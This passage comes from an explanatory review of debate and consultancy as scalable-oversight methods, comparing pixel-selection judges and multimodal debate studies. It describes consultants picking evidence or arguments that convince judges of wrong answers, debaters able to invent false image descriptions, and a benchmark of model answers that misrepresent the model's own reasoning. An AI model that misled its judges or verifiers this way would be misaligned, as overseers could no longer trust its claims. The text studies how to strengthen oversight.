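Selection accuracy fell by between 3.1 and 22.8 points when the strongest consultant replaced the weakest. There were so many sets of cells to search that a strong consultant could often find one that made a wrong class look convincing. Accuracy with debate stayed roughly level because the opponent chose half the cells and could undermine misleading evidence.

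However, debate hardly improved on the weakest agents. Its advantage was at most 2.9 points, even at the skill level that suited it best. The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly stopped the first agent from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Averaging the judge's opinion over many random views worked almost as well, but this depends on random evidence being informative. Random lines from a book, for instance, would rarely answer a particular question about it.

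The strongest four-turn debate raised judge accuracy from 60.6% to 89.9% on MNIST digits, but only from 39.3% to 42.9% on CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Training the judge on chosen evidence

A judge trained on random cells doesn't account for an agent choosing the cells for a purpose. The researchers therefore trained new judges on the cells that the agents selected, and the agents adapted as each judge improved. The judges learned to name the true class. The MNIST judge reached 95.79% accuracy when a consultant chose the cells.

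Debate had no clear advantage over consultancy once the judges had this training. The table gives results on MNIST for debates in which each side revealed its two cells together. In the first two columns of results, the judge did not know which class the first agent had proposed:

| Method | Judge accuracy, proposal hidden | Selection accuracy, proposal hidden | Judge accuracy, proposal shown |
|---|---|---|---|
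| Consultancy | 95.8% | same by design | 94.4% |
| Debate, opponent only criticises | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Debate, opponent proposes a class before revealing cells | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Debate, opponent proposes a class at the end | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% |

In the third row, the first agent proposed the right digit 94% of the time, but the judge did no better than it did with randomly chosen cells. The two agents often proposed the same digit, and when they did, neither gained anything by revealing useful evidence.

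A judge that could see the first agent's proposal mostly learned to adopt it. This still worked because training penalised the judge for believing false claims it could have detected from the cells, so the agents usually did best by proposing the true class.

On CIFAR-10, with a smaller search, judge accuracy was 45.9% with debate and 45.0% with consultancy. The researchers estimate that this difference is not statistically significant. Averaging the judge's opinion over random views gave 45.8%, while a network that saw the whole image scored 67.4%. Letting the agents attach a one-bit message to each cell didn't help, and the agents seem to have used the messages mostly to repeat the first agent's proposal.

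### Why judges trained only to check a claim failed

The researchers also trained thirteen judges to give a single output for whether the first agent's claim was correct, instead of naming the class. This may seem the most natural way to train a verifier. Ten of the judges ended with selection accuracy between 9.8% and 10.3%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The other three reached at most 20.4%.

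The judges' training loss, which measures their prediction errors, fell steadily all the same. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge ignores the image and gives every claim the same probability of being true. The agent then has no reason to prefer the true class, so only about 10% of its claims are true. If the judge learns to give every claim a probability of 10%, its average loss is

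$$-0.1\ln 0.1-0.9\ln 0.9\approx 0.33.$$

A judge that gives every claim a probability of 50% has a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The loss can therefore fall by half even if the judge learns only the base rate. Macro-F1 can likewise rise without the judge getting any better.

A judge trained to name the class can't improve in this way. If it ignores the image and gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, its loss stays at $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. To do better, it has to learn which evidence goes with which class. It is also given the true class of every image during training, even when the agent proposed a wrong one. When a claim is false, a judge trained only on claims learns that one class is wrong, but not which of the other nine is right.

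The researchers don't report how often the failed judges accepted true and false claims, so we can't confirm that the judges simply learned the base rate. They explain the failure more generally, arguing that a judge needs training on exactly what the system is supposed to produce, which here is the right class.

This failure matters for any verifier that judges claims from a model that adapts to its verdicts. If the model made only false claims and the verifier rejected them all, every verdict would be right, but the model would never give a right answer. A verifier can therefore be highly accurate on the claims it receives and still not provide a useful training signal.

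Training on individual claims can still work. REVERSE learned to flag false phrases in its descriptions from a fixed set of true and altered phrases. Showing the failed judges one true and one false claim about each image might fix them, since a constant answer would then be right only half the time, but the researchers did not test this.

Their own solution is to train the judge as a classifier, which requires a fixed list of classes. For open-ended questions, they suggest asking the judge how likely each proposed answer is to be correct. They consider how best to train such a judge an open problem.

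All these judges were small image networks that learned ten classes from scratch. A multimodal language model already connects the names of many things with how they look, and it can follow an argument in words. It might not fail in the same way, and it might benefit more from a debate.

### Early tests with multimodal models

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate and consultancy on nine sets of questions, including MMMU, which has college-level questions about images. They reduced each question to two options, the right answer and a random wrong one, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time.

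Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. But the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always accepted the consultant's answer would score 50%, even if it could have answered every question correctly on its own. The judge's unaided accuracy is a harder baseline to beat.

By that standard, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as it did with the image questions, the results were mixed, and weaker judges gained little or nothing from debate.

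Gemini Pro 1.5 was both the debater and the only multimodal judge, so the image questions did not test a weak judge. Because the judge had the same ability as the debater and saw the same image, a debate could help only by pointing out something the judge had overlooked.

Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use models. Across their tasks, the consultant convinced judges of wrong answers as easily as right ones. When an opponent argued against the first debater, judges did much better if the first debater had chosen a wrong answer and slightly worse if it had chosen the right one.

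### A judge that cannot see the image

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had pairs of multimodal models debate questions about images, and a text-only model, which lacked the debaters' access to the images, decided between them. The judge saw the question, each debater's description of the image and two rounds of arguments. It rated each argument on criteria such as relevance and credibility, and checked whether the argument agreed with the same debater's description.

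The debates covered only questions on which the two models disagreed, and each model defended its own answer. The questions came from MME, MMMU and MathVista. The table gives accuracy on the questions where each model disagreed with one of the others:

| Debater | Debater alone | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
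| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

The first column of results shows how accurate the debaters were on their own, so it doesn't measure how much the judge gained. A judge that picked one of the two answers at random would, on average, match the debaters' mean accuracy, which is roughly 42% over the four rows. Debate was about 17 points better than a random pick.

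Always trusting Qwen, the strongest debater, would be a harder baseline to beat. On the questions where Qwen disagreed with another model, Qwen was right 55.0% of the time and the judge was right 60.5% of the time, so the debate added only 5.5 percentage points.

Some of the judge's accuracy may also come from its own knowledge. The judge was a version of Qwen trained to reason, with 32 billion parameters, over four times as many as each debater. Its only weakness was that it couldn't see the images. It may have been able to answer some of the college-level questions from the text alone, and it could reject both debaters' answers to a multiple-choice question. Adhikari and Lapata's main comparison doesn't include the judge's accuracy from the question alone or from the two image descriptions without a debate. With those two scores, readers could tell how much the judge's knowledge, the descriptions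 and the arguments each contributed.

Consultancy made the judge too trusting. Most consultants convinced it much more often than they were right, whereas in debate a model's share of wins was usually close to its accuracy. But the judge had no independent way to check what either debater described. Agents in the pixel experiments could only select evidence, but here a debater could invent it, for example by describing a white head on a dark-headed bird. If its story was consistent and its opponent didn't object convincingly, the judge might believe it. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that a fluent model with a false description can mislead the judge.

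The judge's explanations can also serve as training data, without human labels. Training LLaVA-OneVision on explanations from debates raised its average accuracy from 63.2% to 67.5% on datasets not used in training, while explanations from consultancy raised it only to 65.0%. The explanations may therefore be useful even when the judge can't verify every statement in them, although some of the gain could come from learning to write out reasoning before answering.

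### Debaters that show parts of the image

If the judge can see the image, debaters can support their arguments with evidence from it. In *Debate with Images* (ICML 2026), Fang, Hou and colleagues let debaters zoom in on parts of an image, draw boxes and estimate distances. The judge saw the original image, the arguments and the marked or enlarged parts. The same model seems to have been both debater and judge, so the help came from examining the image further rather than from a stronger model.

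The main task was to detect deception, defined as giving an answer that misrepresents the model's own reasoning. In one example, a model reasons that a wide-angle lens makes a kitchen look larger, then tells the user that the kitchen is very spacious. The judge sees both the reasoning and the answer. The other task that required close attention to images was HallusionBench, a set of questions that a model can't answer without looking at the picture.

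The table compares each judge's accuracy with and without debate. For HallusionBench, it also gives the better of two simpler methods, reasoning step by step or taking a majority vote across three models:

| Judge | Deception, alone | Deception, with debate | HallusionBench, alone | HallusionBench, simpler method | HallusionBench, with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 76.0% | 60.1% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
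| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 82.2% | 66.2% | 73.6% | 75.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1% | 80.0% | 66.5% | 67.2% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.6% | 77.3% | 67.0% | 68.2% | 70.9% |

On HallusionBench, debate improved on the unaided judge by 1.2 to 9.1 points, but its advantage over the better of the simpler methods was never more than 2.7 points. For GPT-4o, asking for step-by-step reasoning produced most of the gain.

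GPT-4o's 14.5-point improvement at detecting deception is also less impressive than it looks, because debate mainly made GPT-4o more willing to call an answer deceptive. Its published error rates imply that about 71% of the answers were deceptive, so a judge that called every answer deceptive would have beaten GPT-4o's unaided score. Alone, GPT-4o detected 50% of the deceptive answers and wrongly called 10% of the honest ones deceptive. Its scores with debate imply that these rates rose to about 77% and 26%. Balanced accuracy therefore rose from 70% to about 75%, and sensitivity, $d'$, rose from about 1.3 to 1.4.

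Visual evidence helped Claude more than GPT-4o. Claude's accuracy at detecting deception fell from 76.1% to 74.5% when the debaters could only argue in words, but rose to 80.0% when they could also show parts of the image. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 14.5 points when the debaters could do both, and 12 of those points came from words alone.

Giving the debaters more tools did not always help. In a separate test with two debaters and two rounds, Qwen scored 73.3% when the debaters could only zoom in and 68.4% when they had every tool. Fang and colleagues suggest that detecting deception depends on fine visual details, and that a wide choice of tools can distract a model from them.
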